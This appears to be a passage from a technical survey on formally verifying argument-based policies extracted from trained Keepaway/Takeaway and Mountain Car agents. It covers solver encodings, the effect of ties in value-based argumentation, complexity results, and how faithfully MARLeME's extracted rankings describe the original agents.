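The proof also assumes that taker i judges every condition from the same state. If takers rely on messages instead, and taker 2 wrongly reports that it is nearest, taker 1 has to weigh TB(2) against TB(1), so the unpublished part of taker 1's ranking then matters.

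### A ranking that refutes the heuristic

In the model that Otero and colleagues extracted from their own takers, taker 1's list runs O(1,4), A(1,4), C(1,4), F(1,4), then TB(1). Given this order, we can look by hand, rather than with a solver, for a state that breaks the heuristic. Taker 1 should be nearest to K1 while K4 is open. The following positions, in field units with K1 at the centre, are an example.

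| K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | Taker 1 | Taker 2 | Taker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (12, 0) | (0, −14) | (0, 16) | (3, 5) | (8, 0) | (0, −9) |

Taker 1 is 5.8 units from K1, and the other two takers are 8 and 9 units from K1. Taker 2 stands directly between K1 and K2, and taker 3 between K1 and K3. K4 is open because, as seen from K1, the closest taker to it by angle is taker 1, which is 31° away. Under the expert's order, taker 1 tackles, taker 2 marks K2 and taker 3 marks K3, which looks like good play.

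In the extracted model, TB(1) loses to O(1,4) if O(1,4) gets in. But a keeper that is open for one taker is open for all of them, so O(2,4) and O(3,4) apply too, and both conflict with O(1,4). The published list doesn't give their places in taker 1's ranking. By Lemma 2, taker 1 marks K4 unless one of two things is true of that ranking:

- O(2,4) ranks above O(1,4) and also above both arguments for taker 2 to mark K2.
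- O(3,4) ranks above O(1,4) and also above both arguments for taker 3 to mark K3.

In either case, taker 1's model assigns K4 to a teammate, and taker 1 tackles after all.

In the published table, taker 2's list includes F(1,2), even though that argument is advice for taker 1. This may be a misprint for F(2,2). If instead the lists cover all 39 arguments, O(1,4) is the strongest argument in taker 1's whole ranking, and taker 1 certainly marks K4.

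The question becomes irrelevant if taker 1 is moved two units sideways, to (1, 5). Taker 1 is still nearest to K1, but it is now only 11° away from K4, so K4 is no longer open and the three "open keeper" arguments no longer apply. Taker 1 still makes the smallest angle with K4 and is still the closest taker to it, so A(1,4) and C(1,4) apply. No argument for a teammate to mark K4 applies, and K4 is not far from taker 1, at only 11 units. Only one applicable argument, TB(1), attacks A(1,4), and it ranks three places lower. A(1,4) therefore enters in round one whatever the rest of the ranking is, and taker 1 marks K4 while standing about five units from the ball.

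This refutes the heuristic for taker 1, and the failure is not limited to one unusual position. When taker 1 is nearest to K1, its model allows it to tackle only if none of the four arguments for marking K4 applies or a teammate is already marking K4. Taker 3's list follows the same pattern with K3 instead of K4, so a similar state refutes the heuristic for taker 3. Taker 2's list puts tackling first, and the proof in the previous subsection covers it, although its model agreed with the original agent in only 41% of sampled states.

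### What ties do

Both lemmas require a strict ranking, but the expert's order has ties. The 39 arguments share only five values, and two of those values rank equally. Of the 327 pairs of arguments that attack each other, 111 are tied. Ranking "smallest angle" above "closest taker" still leaves 75 ties, because arguments with the same value, such as two "closest taker" arguments, remain tied.

Bench-Capon's definition makes both attacks succeed in a tie, while the wording in Otero and colleagues makes both fail. They say in a footnote that their looser preference relation involves no "loss of generality", which is true for strict rankings but not for ties.

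The next state shows how much depends on the convention.

| K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | Taker 1 | Taker 2 | Taker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−2, 12) | (16, 0) | (0, 22) | (8, 1) | (17, −6) | (0, 5) |

Taker 3 is closest to K1, and TB(3) defeats all of taker 3's other arguments. Taker 1 makes the smallest angle with K3, and taker 2 is closest to K3, so A(1,3) and C(2,3) both apply and tie. K4 is more than 15 units from every taker, so takers 1 and 2 also have the weaker arguments F(1,4) and F(2,4) for marking it.

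| Treatment of the tie between A(1,3) and C(2,3) | Taker 1 | Taker 2 | Taker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | no recommendation | no recommendation | tackle |
| Both attacks fail | mark K3 | mark K3 | tackle |
| Smallest angle ranks higher | mark K3 | mark K4 | tackle |
| Closest taker ranks higher | mark K4 | mark K3 | tackle |

Breaking the tie in either direction covers both K3 and K4. If both attacks fail, two takers go to K3 and none to K4, which contradicts Gao and Toni's theorem that no action goes to two agents. Under the same convention, a taker that is closest to both K2 and K3 and has no stronger advice is told to mark both.

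If both attacks succeed, A(1,3) and C(2,3) keep each other out of the extension. A(1,3) also defeats the weaker F(1,4), and nothing in the extension defeats A(1,3), so F(1,4) has no defence and stays out. F(2,4) stays out for the same reason. All four arguments are therefore undecided, a status that Dung's theorem rules out for well-founded frameworks. If the takers tackle by default, all three again run at K1.

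A theorem by Atkinson and Bench-Capon guarantees a unique, nonempty result whenever no cycle of attacks stays within a single value, but it doesn't rule this out because it needs a strict order over the values. A(1,3) and C(2,3) promote different values, so their mutual attack meets the condition on cycles, but the two values are tied. The proof breaks each cycle where an argument with a less preferred value attacks one with a more preferred value, and a cycle between equal values has no such point. Bench-Capon's published procedure for computing the result doesn't resolve the tie either. It accepts every undefeated argument, removes those arguments and whatever they defeat, and repeats until no undefeated argument is left. For this state it accepts TB(3) and then halts, so takers 1 and 2 still get no recommendation.

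Some ties do not affect the outcome. In an example with two takers from Gao and Toni, taker 1 is nearest to the ball and makes the smallest angle with K3, while taker 2 is closest to K3. A(1,3) and C(2,3) tie again, but this time TB(1) defeats A(1,3), so C(2,3) is accepted under either convention. Taker 1 therefore tackles and taker 2 marks K3.

Even without a tie, a taker with an applicable argument can end up with no recommendation. Whenever K4 is open, all three takers have an argument for marking it, but at most one is recommended to do so. A taker that isn't chosen and has no other applicable argument gets no recommendation.

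Ties change the condition for following a heuristic. If tied arguments' attacks on each other both succeed, the check must include attackers tied with H as well as those ranked above it. If both fail, tied attackers can't keep H out of the extension, but they can be in it alongside H, so showing that H is in the extension no longer determines what the taker does. The tackling proof works for the expert's order under either convention, because the only attackers tied with TB(i) are the two teammates' tackling arguments, and neither applies when taker i is strictly nearest to K1.

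## Checking the property with solvers and model checkers

A solver automates the search for a counterexample. It takes a list of formulas with unknowns and looks for values that make all of them true. To check a policy, one writes formulas that encode the possible states, which arguments apply in each state, which of those arguments are in the grounded extension, and the negation of the property. If the solver finds values, they describe a state that breaks the property. If it shows that no such values exist, the property holds in every state. A solver can also time out or return "unknown" without settling whether the property holds.

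SMT solvers such as Z3 suit this job because they combine yes-or-no logic with arithmetic on real numbers. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories".)

### Turning conditions into formulas

The unknowns should be the players' positions rather than the distances and angles that Gao and Toni use to describe each state to a taker. A solver would treat those distances and angles as unrelated numbers, so it might return a taker 3 units from K1 and 20 units from K2 even though K1 and K2 are only 5 units apart.

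The list also leaves some conditions undecided, because it omits the distances between teammates and keepers. For example, a taker that sees only this list cannot always know whether it is the closest to K3. Suppose the taker is 5 units from K1, and K3 is 20 units from K1 and 20° to the taker's left as seen from K1. A teammate is also 20 units from K1, either 60° to the taker's left or 60° to its right. The taker is 15.4 units from K3, while the teammate is 13.7 units from K3 if it is on the left and 25.7 if it is on the right. All the listed numbers can be the same in both cases.

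With positions as unknowns and K1 at (0, 0), every condition becomes a polynomial inequality. "Closest taker" compares squared distances to avoid square roots, and "far keeper" requires every squared distance to exceed 225. For angles, T1·K2 denotes the dot product of two positions (the product of their x-coordinates plus the product of their y-coordinates), and rᵢ is taker i's distance from K1. The cosine of the angle between taker i and keeper j is Ti·Kj divided by the product of rᵢ and the distance from K1 to Kj. A smaller angle has a larger cosine, so taker 1 makes a smaller angle with K2 than taker 2 does exactly when r₂(T1·K2) > r₁(T2·K2). "Open keeper" requires the cosine of each taker's angle with the keeper to be below that of 15°, about 0.966.

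Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any system of polynomial inequalities has a solution over the real numbers. The running time can grow very quickly with the number of unknowns, so it is worth some effort to keep encodings small.

Encoding acceptance takes one more formula per argument. The second lemma of the previous section implies that, under a strict ranking, an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when it applies and no stronger conflicting argument is in the extension.

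### A complete encoding for two takers

The smaller game in Gao and Toni's companion paper has two takers, three keepers and three kinds of argument, for ten arguments in total. The table encodes this game with "smallest angle" ranked above "closest taker". It lists the arguments from strongest to weakest, and d² is squared distance.

| Argument | Applies when | In the extension if it applies and none of these is in |
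|---|---|---|
| TB(1) | r₁ < r₂ | – |
| TB(2) | r₂ < r₁ | TB(1) |
| A(1,2) | r₂(T1·K2) > r₁(T2·K2) | TB(1) |
| A(1,3) | r₂(T1·K3) > r₁(T2·K3) | TB(1), A(1,2) |
| A(2,2) | r₁(T2·K2) > r₂(T1·K2) | TB(2), A(1,2) |
| A(2,3) | r₁(T2·K3) > r₂(T1·K3) | TB(2), A(1,3), A(2,2) |
| C(1,2) | d²(T1,K2) < d²(T2,K2) | TB(1), A(1,3), A(2,2) |
| C(1,3) | d²(T1,K3) < d²(T2,K3) | TB(1), A(1,2), A(2,3), C(1,2) |
| C(2,2) | d²(T2,K2) < d²(T1,K2) | TB(2), A(1,2), A(2,3), C(1,2) |
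| C(2,3) | d²(T2,K3) < d²(T1,K3) | TB(2), A(1,3), A(2,2), C(1,3), C(2,2) |

A few more formulas describe the possible states:

- Every coordinate lies between −40 and 40.
- r₁ and r₂ are positive, with r₁² = T1·T1 and r₂² = T2·T2.
- 0 < K2·K2 ≤ K3·K3, because K2 is the keeper nearest to K1.

The strict inequalities settle exact ties in distance or angle. In a tie, neither taker's argument applies.

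Suppose the expert wants taker 2 to mark K3 whenever taker 1 is nearer to the ball and taker 2 makes the smaller angle with K3 but not with K2. The negated property holds when r₁ < r₂, A(2,3) applies, A(2,2) does not apply, and neither A(2,3) nor C(2,3) is in the extension.

These formulas have no solution. A(2,3) could stay out only if TB(2), A(1,3) or A(2,2) were in. TB(2) requires r₂ < r₁, A(1,3) requires the reverse of the inequality for A(2,3), and the property excludes A(2,2). The solver can reach this contradiction without working out anyone's position.

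Moving the four "closest taker" arguments above the four "smallest angle" arguments changes the result. The formulas now have solutions, and this is one of them:

| K1 | K2 | K3 | Taker 1 | Taker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (12, 0) | (0, 14) | (3, 0) | (12, 3) |

TB(1), A(1,2), A(2,3), C(1,3) and C(2,2) apply. Taker 1 tackles, which rules out its two marking arguments. C(2,2) now outranks A(2,3), so taker 2 marks K2. This is a counterexample, and it is also poor play because taker 1 is already in the path of a pass to K2 and K3 is free.

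The formulas that describe the states need as much care as the rest. If they are too loose, the solver may return an impossible state as a counterexample, which a person can inspect and reject. For example, the limits of −40 and 40 allow two players to be 80 units apart on a field 40 units wide. If the formulas are too tight, they can exclude the only states that break the property, and the solver's output will not show this.

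### Ties need another encoding

The expert's original order ties angle with distance. In the state above, A(2,3) and C(2,2) tie and defeat each other, so neither is in the grounded extension and taker 2 gets no recommendation. It would be wrong to adapt the table in the obvious way, by writing that an argument is in exactly when it applies and none of its defeaters, including tied ones, is in. Those formulas force exactly one of the two arguments in, and a solver may return either one.

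This error can produce a false proof. If someone used the solver to check whether taker 2 always gets a recommendation when taker 1 is nearer to the ball and A(2,3) applies, it would find no counterexample, although the state above is one.

A correct encoding follows the round-by-round procedure for computing the grounded extension, with one Boolean variable for each argument in each round. An argument is in the set after a round if it applies and each of its applicable defeaters is defeated by an argument that was in the set after the previous round. Each round adds at least one argument until the procedure stops, so ten rounds are enough for ten arguments.

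### How many cases there are

The number of arguments does not reliably indicate how difficult a check is. Takeaway's 39 arguments have 2³⁹ subsets, about 550 billion, but hardly any of these can be the set of applicable arguments in a state. Leaving exact ties aside, one of the three takers is nearest to K1, which gives 3 possibilities. For each of three keepers, one taker makes the smallest angle, which gives 27 possibilities, and one taker is closest, which gives another 27. Each of these keepers is open for all takers or for none, which gives 8 possibilities, and far for all takers or for none, which gives another 8. Multiplying these gives 139,968 combinations.

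| Task | Arguments | Subsets of the arguments | Patterns the conditions allow, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 1,200 | about 10³⁶¹ | 400 |
| Takeaway, 3 takers | 39 | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 139,968 |
| Takeaway, 4 takers | 68 | about 3 × 10²⁰ | 67,108,864 |
| Takeaway, 5 takers | 105 | about 4 × 10³¹ | 50,000,000,000 |

The argument counts follow Gao and Toni's formula, 4N² + N for N takers. Kazhdan and colleagues' written definition lets the keeper's number run from 1 to 4. Taken literally, this definition gives 51 arguments for three takers, but 12 of them are for marking the keeper who has the ball, which is not an available action.

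For three takers, a short program can list all 139,968 patterns and compute the extension in each. If the property holds in every pattern, that completes the proof without any geometry. If it fails in some, a solver has to determine whether any placement of the players produces one of the failing patterns. For five takers, the list is so long that it is better to give the whole problem to the solver.

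A solver is also necessary when the property uses numbers that the arguments do not. For example, an expert might call a keeper open at 20°, while the policy's arguments use 15°. Solvers that handle arithmetic can also prove a property for a whole family of policies. If the threshold for "far" is left as an unknown between 10 and 15 units, a single proof covers both published versions of Takeaway and every version with a threshold between theirs.

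Checking Mountain Car only requires a list of 400 cells, but the cwells' boundaries overlap. Kazhdan and colleagues' velocity ranges include both endpoints, so a velocity of exactly zero belongs to two ranges, and at least six arguments apply instead of three. This occurs in every episode, because the car starts at zero velocity in the OpenAI Gym version they used. The strongest of these arguments is also the strongest in one of the two neighbouring cells, so if the policy takes the recommended action in both cells, it also takes it on the boundary.

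### Worst-case difficulty

Researchers in argumentation have classified several related problems by how solving time grows with the size of the framework. A problem in NP may need exponential time to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check, while for a problem in co-NP, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is in the class and is as hard as any other problem there.

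| Question about one argument | What varies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | nothing | polynomial time |
| Is it accepted under some value order? | the ranking | NP-complete |
| Is it accepted under every value order? | the ranking | co-NP-complete |
| Is it in the grounded extension for some choice of uncertain arguments? | which arguments are present | NP-complete |
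| Is it in the grounded extension for every such choice? | which arguments are present | co-NP-complete |

*Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) cites the polynomial result that explains why running an argument-based policy takes little computation. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) attributes the results on value orders to Dunne and Bench-Capon. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is acceptable under every ranking of the values.

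Those questions hold the arguments fixed and change the ranking, so they correspond to stability in a single state. A "for all states" check instead holds the ranking fixed and changes which arguments apply. In Takeaway, the worst case matters little even for a stability check, because five values have only 120 strict orders and testing every order in every pattern takes about 16.8 million cases. But if each of the 39 arguments has its own place in the ranking, as in the extracted models, there are about 2 × 10⁴⁶ orders, too many to list.

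The last two rows come closer to "for all states". They concern incomplete frameworks, in which some arguments are certain to be present and others may or may not be. A completion specifies which of the uncertain arguments are present. In *Formal Argumentation and Modal Logic*, Chesñevar, Dix and colleagues (2025) describe these frameworks as a model of what a debater knows about an opponent's arguments.

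A short construction from logical formulas made of clauses such as "x or not y" shows why these problems are hard. Each variable x becomes an uncertain argument x, which attacks an argument "not x" that is certain. Each clause also becomes an argument. The arguments for the parts of a clause attack it, and every clause attacks one final argument. The final argument is in the grounded extension of some completion exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether a solution exists is the standard NP-complete problem. Adding an argument that only the final one attacks gives the version for every completion.

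An incomplete framework matches Takeaway only approximately, because each uncertain argument can be present or absent independently of the others. The completions would include one in which all three takers are nearest to K1 at once. If the tackling argument is accepted in every completion, it is accepted in every real state where it applies, but the converse fails. In the first extracted model, TB(1) is accepted in every real state where it applies, but it could be rejected in a completion that also contains TB(2).

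Chesñevar and colleagues report a logical law that explains this mismatch. In an incomplete framework, if it is certain that at least one of several arguments is present, then one particular argument among them must be certain. Takeaway breaks this law because one of the three tackling arguments always applies, but which one varies. No incomplete framework can therefore represent exactly the patterns that occur in the game. A list of possible worlds, each with its own framework, can represent them exactly, and the survey describes models of this kind.

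### What model checkers have verified

A model checker works on a transition system, a set of states and the moves between them. It explores every reachable state and checks whether a formula about what happens over time holds. Several researchers have applied model checkers to argumentation, though not to policies like the ones above.

D'Souza, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling & Verification of a Multi-Agent Argumentation System using NuSMV*, modelled a negotiation between two agents over resources. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts, refuses or challenges it. They used the model checker NuSMV to check three statements, each meant as the negation of a desirable property, and it refuted all three. One statement was that the resource is never transferred after an offer is accepted, and NuSMV returned a run in which it is.

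The run shows only that an accepted offer can lead to a transfer. Showing that it always does would require checking the positive statement, that every acceptance eventually leads to a transfer, and getting the answer "true". The other two results have the same limitation.

Jha and colleagues turned debates into transition systems. A proponent puts forward an argument, then an opponent and the proponent take turns attacking each other's latest argument. The researchers proved that the first argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a strategy that always ends with an argument the opponent cannot attack. A model checker can test for such a strategy. They ran one called MCMAS on random frameworks and compared it with CoQuiAAS, a program written specifically for argumentation. The two programs gave the same answers, but their average running times differed greatly.

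| Arguments | MCMAS, fewer attacks | MCMAS, more attacks | CoQuiAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 s | 1.4 s | 0.005 s |
| 40 | 3.6 s | 11.6 s | 0.005 s |
| 60 | 618 s | 1,532 s | 0.005–0.006 s |
| 80 | 1,683 s | over 1,800 s | 0.006 s |

MCMAS spent most of this time computing which stages of the debate were reachable. A related checker ran out of memory at ten arguments for preferred extensions, a more permissive standard of acceptance.

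Each of these runs checks one fixed framework, which corresponds to a single state of a Takeaway match. Between 7 and 25 arguments apply in such a state. Checking the 139,968 patterns would take almost seven hours at 0.17 seconds each, or about 12 minutes at CoQuiAAS's speed. The result also does not apply to how a match unfolds, because "time" in the temporal formula means the order of moves in a debate.

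In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) do the verification before the argumentation. In their example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy and ranks safety first, then its own good condition, then a neighbour's privacy. It can cut through the neighbour's garden, cross the road away from the crosswalk, or use the crosswalk and step in water. They use modal logic, here a logic of what is true after a sequence of actions, to verify that each route reaches the pharmacy and to determine which values it promotes or harms. Those results become arguments for and against the routes, and the grounded extension selects the crosswalk.

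One of their general results fails when plans tie. Under that result, some plan is accepted whenever an argument for a plan is not defeated by an objection based on a more important value. But if two routes face no objections and both promote safety, they defeat each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. Chesñevar and colleagues present a revised version in which each argument carries a set of values. The robot's choice then depends on how it compares these sets. With one method it takes the crosswalk, and with another it accepts no route.

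The same survey describes a logic for coalitions, in which argumentation determines which groups of agents can form and temporal logic determines what a group can bring about. The logic's model-checking algorithm may have to consider every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each additional agent.

None of these works verified a policy extracted from a learned agent. People wrote the negotiation, the street map and the coalition examples, and a program generated the debates at random. The tools would also accept an extracted ranking, so the gap seems to reflect researchers' interests more than any technical obstacle.

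### Adding the rest of the match

To prove that every match ends, a model checker needs a transition system for the whole game. If each of the seven players and the ball occupies one of 1,600 unit squares, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ arrangements, not counting speeds. Squares five units wide reduce this to about 3 × 10¹⁴, but then a single arrangement can include both positions where taker 1 is nearest to the ball and positions where taker 2 is. The model has to allow both possibilities, which may make a true property impossible to prove.

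An alternative is to give an SMT solver one copy of the positions for each decision and link the copies with formulas for movement. Takers decide every half second, so ten seconds of play needs about 20 copies. The result covers only those ten seconds.

Both methods need a model of the environment. Takeaway is unusually easy to model because the keepers follow a fixed program, which one could translate line by line. The simulator also adds random noise to movement, so the model has to bound the noise or work with probabilities. A proof against these keepers would not cover keepers that pass earlier.

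A single omission from a simulator can keep a guarantee from carrying over to the real system. Mountain Car's simulator computes the next position and velocity with a simple formula, and one could try to prove from it that pushing in the direction of motion eventually gets the car up the hill. But the formula leaves out friction. If friction on a real track were stronger than the engine, the car could never gain energy and would stay in the valley even if it followed the verified policy exactly.

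### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about programs used to take a great deal of work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, passes much of this work to SMT solvers. Its users still often have to add hints that require knowledge of logic, and its developers have proposed a tool in which language models write the hints.

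Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will make verification much cheaper. Mistakes in a language model's proofs do little harm, because a small, trustworthy proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Language models already write proofs that such checkers accept.

For argument-based policies, the most obvious use of language models is to prove theorems that can't be expressed as a solver query. A query to an SMT solver covers one team size. Showing that the nearest taker tackles in a team of any size requires a general proof, which a language model could write for a proof checker such as Lean. Language models could also write the encodings, but a checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong formula. It would miss the faulty treatment of ties above, so a person still has to compare the formulas with the policy as it runs.

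A proof about an extracted ranking has no premises about the trained takers whose recorded play produced the ranking, so making the proof easier does not show that its result holds for those takers.

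## Extracting an argument-based model from a learned agent and measuring its fidelity

MARLeME, Kazhdan and colleagues' extraction program, uses only recorded play, so it can describe agents that work in very different ways. The Mountain Car agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. The takers used tile coding rather than a neural network. Tile coding covers the state space with overlapping grids, learns a number for each cell and adds up the numbers for the cells that contain the current state.

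The user supplies everything else: the arguments, the attack rule, a default order of the arguments, and a number p that sets how much evidence it takes to depart from that order.

### From recorded play to a ranking

For each recorded state, MARLeME finds the applicable arguments and separates those that recommend the action the agent took from those that recommend something else. For each pair of an argument A from the first group and an argument B from the second, it adds one to the weight of the arrow from A to B in a graph. The final weight is the number of recorded states in which both arguments applied and the agent did what A recommended instead of what B recommended.

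An agent that follows A in some states and B in others produces arrows in both directions, and no ranking can be consistent with both. MARLeME deletes every arrow whose weight is below p. If p is high enough, no loops are left, and the program can list the arguments so that every remaining arrow points down the list. Usually many lists meet that requirement, so whenever several arguments could come next, the program picks the one that comes first in the default order.

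Leaving its teammates aside, suppose taker 1's record involves three arguments. T is "tackle if nearest to K1", A is "mark K2 if you make the smallest angle with it", and O is "mark K3 if it is open". The default is the expert's order: T, A, O.

| Applicable arguments | States | What the taker did | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A | 100 | tackled in 70, marked K2 in 30 | T→A 70, A→T 30 |
| T and O | 20 | marked K3 in all 20 | O→T 20 |
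| A and O | 20 | marked K2 in 12, marked K3 in 8 | A→O 12, O→A 8 |

To break the loop between T and A, p has to be at least 31, which leaves T→A as the only arrow. Either T or O could then come first. The default order puts T first, so the ranking is T, A, O. It matches the taker in 82 of the 140 states, a fidelity of 59%.

The ranking O, T, A would have matched 98 states, or 70%. The taker chose O's advice over T's in all 20 states where both applied, but that was too few to keep the O→T arrow from being pruned. Subtracting opposing counts first would have worked better here, because it gives T→A 40, O→T 20 and A→O 4, and deleting the weakest arrow leaves O, T, A. MARLeME does not compute fidelity while it sorts, so it can miss the best ranking.

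In this example, the default order matters as much as the record. If the default is reversed to O, A, T while p stays at 31, the program returns O, T, A. If p is above 70, no arrows remain and the program returns the user's default order.

Because p is a number of states, not a percentage, one closely contested pair in a common situation can force a higher p for every other pair. The less an agent behaves as if it had a fixed ranking, the more of its extracted ranking comes from the user. Neither Kazhdan's team nor Otero's reports the default order or the value of p.

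The graph omits some comparisons. A(1,4) and C(1,4) both recommend that taker 1 mark K4, so either both match the taker's action or neither does, and no arrow connects them. A state in which no applicable argument recommends the taker's action changes no counter, so the clearest departures from the expert's advice do not affect the ranking.

The published algorithm compares an argument's conclusion with the recorded action, but it doesn't specify how to do this for arguments addressed to teammates, such as whether "taker 2 should mark K4" agrees with taker 1 marking K4. If it disagrees, no arrow starts from an argument addressed to a teammate, and O(1,4) ranks above O(2,4) and O(3,4) as long as the arrows survive pruning. That ranking would supply the fact missing from the earlier counterexample to tackling. If it agrees, the three "open keeper" arguments for K4 always apply together and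 receive identical arrows, so the default order decides which is strongest.

### Two teams of trained takers

Kazhdan and colleagues measured fidelity over 1,000 episodes of each task. The Mountain Car model scored 0.93. It also took 2.96 milliseconds of computing time per episode, compared with 55.3 for the original, but the car didn't necessarily reach the top in fewer steps.

Otero and colleagues trained their takers with the same learning method, and the table compares the two extractions.

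| | Fidelity, taker 1 | Taker 2 | Taker 3 | Average | Match length, original takers | Match length, extracted takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazhdan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 9.55 s | 10.71 s |
| Otero and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 9.14 s | 12.16 s |

Average fidelity is the same to two decimal places in both studies, yet the extracted takers needed 12% more time than the originals in the first study and 33% more in the second. In the second study, the gap was also 33% on a 60 × 60 field, but 10% on a 30 × 30 field.

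The strongest arguments for each taker also differ between the studies.

| Rank | Kazhdan, taker 1 | Kazhdan, taker 2 | Kazhdan, taker 3 | Otero, taker 1 | Otero, taker 2 | Otero, taker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TB(1) | TB(2) | TB(3) | O(1,4) | TB(2) | O(3,3) |
| 2 | A(1,3) | A(2,3) | A(3,4) | A(1,4) | A(2,3) | A(3,3) |
| 3 | A(1,2) | C(2,3) | C(3,4) | C(1,4) | C(2,3) | C(3,3) |
| 4 | C(1,2) | O(2,3) | O(3,4) | F(1,4) | A(2,4) | F(3,3) |
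| 5 | C(1,3) | F(2,3) | F(3,4) | TB(1) | F(1,2) | TB(3) |

Both teams seem to have divided the work. In Otero's team, takers 1 and 3 each give one keeper priority over the ball, which leaves most of the tackling to taker 2. If so, the model with a fidelity of 0.41 describes the player that wins the ball most often. That would explain why the extracted team was so slow.

The scores of 0.99 and 0.97 may be less impressive than they look. If taker 1 marks K4 nearly all the time, a model that always marks K4 would score almost as well as a ranking of 39 arguments. Neither study reports such a model's score, so it's hard to judge how much the arguments contribute.

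After tackling, Kazhdan's takers 2 and 3 rank four arguments in the same sequence: smallest angle, closest taker, open keeper, far keeper. This is the expert's order with its tie broken. Otero's takers 1 and 3 also share a sequence, with "open keeper" moved to the front. Within each sequence all four arguments recommend the same action, so the record contains no direct comparisons between them. The sequences could have come from chains of arrows through other arguments, but they more likely came from the default order. Shuffling the four arguments changes none of the model's decisions unless some other argument ranks between them, so the table doesn't show that Otero's taker 1 gives the most weight to whether K4 is open.

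The differences between the studies could arise because the takers came from separate training runs and because Otero and colleagues started the ball near a randomly chosen keeper instead of always in the same place. The default order and p may also have differed.

MARLeME first appeared publicly in a workshop talk on 13 December 2019, listed in KR2ML's *Schedule* (2019). Kazhdan and colleagues' 2020 conference version replaces Mountain Car with Cooperative Navigation, a task in which agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks. Its abstract adds no figures for fidelity or performance.

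### How much of the ranking comes from the expert

When any arguments apply, an extracted taker can act only on the expert's heuristics, even if the original agent acts at random. Suppose a trained taker has learned to tackle whenever both teammates are blocking passes, even if one of them is nearer to K1. None of the 39 arguments expresses this rule. If another tackling argument for that taker applies, MARLeME attributes the behaviour to that argument. Otherwise, the behaviour does not appear in the graph.

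The default order can also make a more specific result circular. If the user supplies the expert's order and prunes heavily, tackling comes first because the expert put it there. The tackling proof then succeeds, but it only restates the expert's opinion.

However, extraction is only partly circular. Where the extracted ranking departs from the default order, only the record could have caused the difference. If Otero and colleagues used the expert's order as their default, the low rank of tackling for takers 1 and 3 is evidence about those takers. The high rank of tackling in Kazhdan's models is harder to interpret, because either the record or the default order could have produced it.

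This problem affects Mountain Car less, because its 1,200 arguments include one for each action in each cell and so can express any policy that takes one action per cell. But the default order still determines the action in any cell where the agent took no single action at least p times. A proof that covers all 400 cells may therefore include many for which the record contains almost no data.

A simple check is to reverse the default order and extract again. In the three-argument example, T stays above A after the reversal, so that part of the ranking comes from the record, while O moves from last to first. For the full game, one could count how many of the 327 pairs of arguments that attack each other have their order fixed by surviving arrows, directly or through a chain. Reporting that count with a published ranking would make the ranking much easier to assess.

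Varying p also gives a baseline. At a very high p, the model is just the default order, so its fidelity is that of the expert's ranking without any extraction. If that ranking already scores 0.85 on some taker, an extracted model that scores 0.86 has learned very little from the data.

Another test is to add arguments that the expert would reject. Each taker has 13 arguments of its own, and pairing each argument's condition with all four actions gives 52. "Mark K2 if you are nearest to K1" applies in the same states as TB(1), so the counters between the two directly record how often the taker tackled and how often it marked K2 in those states. If the taker follows the tackling heuristic, the rival argument should rank below TB(1). A larger set of arguments can fit the record better by chance, so the comparison should use episodes held out from the extraction.

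Researchers should also count the states in which no applicable argument recommends the agent's action. These states limit the fidelity that any ranking can reach, apart from chance matches with the default action. If they made up half of the recorded states for Otero's taker 2, reordering the arguments could not raise fidelity much above 0.5, and the model would need new ones. If they made up only a tenth, the ordering would be at fault. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest adding arguments for their own taker 2, which scored 0.68, but their suggestion is a guess without this count.

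A missing concept can ruin an extracted model, as Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability* (2021), discovered. Their agents played CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. They described each state with ten yes-or-no statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left", and recorded which action the agent took most often under each description. When they let this model control the cart, it failed in a high percentage of runs. They concluded that the agents had learned to recognise a pole that leans but stays stable because of the cart's motion, which the ten statements could not express. With two more statements for this situation, the model worked. (As printed, the new statements apply only when the pole's velocity is exactly zero, so the program presumably allowed some tolerance.)

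### Matching the action without matching the reason

After the repair, the extracted CartPole models succeeded in 78.16% of runs and the original agents in 78.65%. To test whether the two also behaved alike, Climent and colleagues built a mixed agent that chose randomly at each step between the original's action and the model's. It succeeded in 72.95% of runs, whereas mixing the original's actions with random ones succeeded in only 5.54%. The model's actions are therefore mostly compatible with the original's, but the drop of nearly six points from the original's success rate suggests that they are not interchangeable. The extracted models also failed more often than the originals early in a run, around steps 25 to 50, a difference that is not visible in the overall success rates.

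Fidelity compares actions, so it is a stricter test than comparing success rates. But two policies can take the same action for different reasons. Otero and colleagues define the faithfulness of an explanation as how precisely it describes a model's true reasoning process. They then use fidelity to estimate it, and call the explanations for takers 1 and 3 "highly (but not completely) faithful". The scores of 0.99 and 0.97 do not support this description. The models usually pick the same action as the takers, but a taker that adds up numbers from grid cells may be responding to something that none of the arguments represents.

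Changing one condition at a time would test the reasons better. For example, O(1,4) may be the only applicable argument for taker 1 to mark K4, because a teammate is closer to K4 and stands 16° away from it as seen from K1. If the teammate is moved to 14° without changing any other condition, K4 is no longer open, so the extracted model has no argument for marking it. If the trained taker still marks K4, openness was not its reason.

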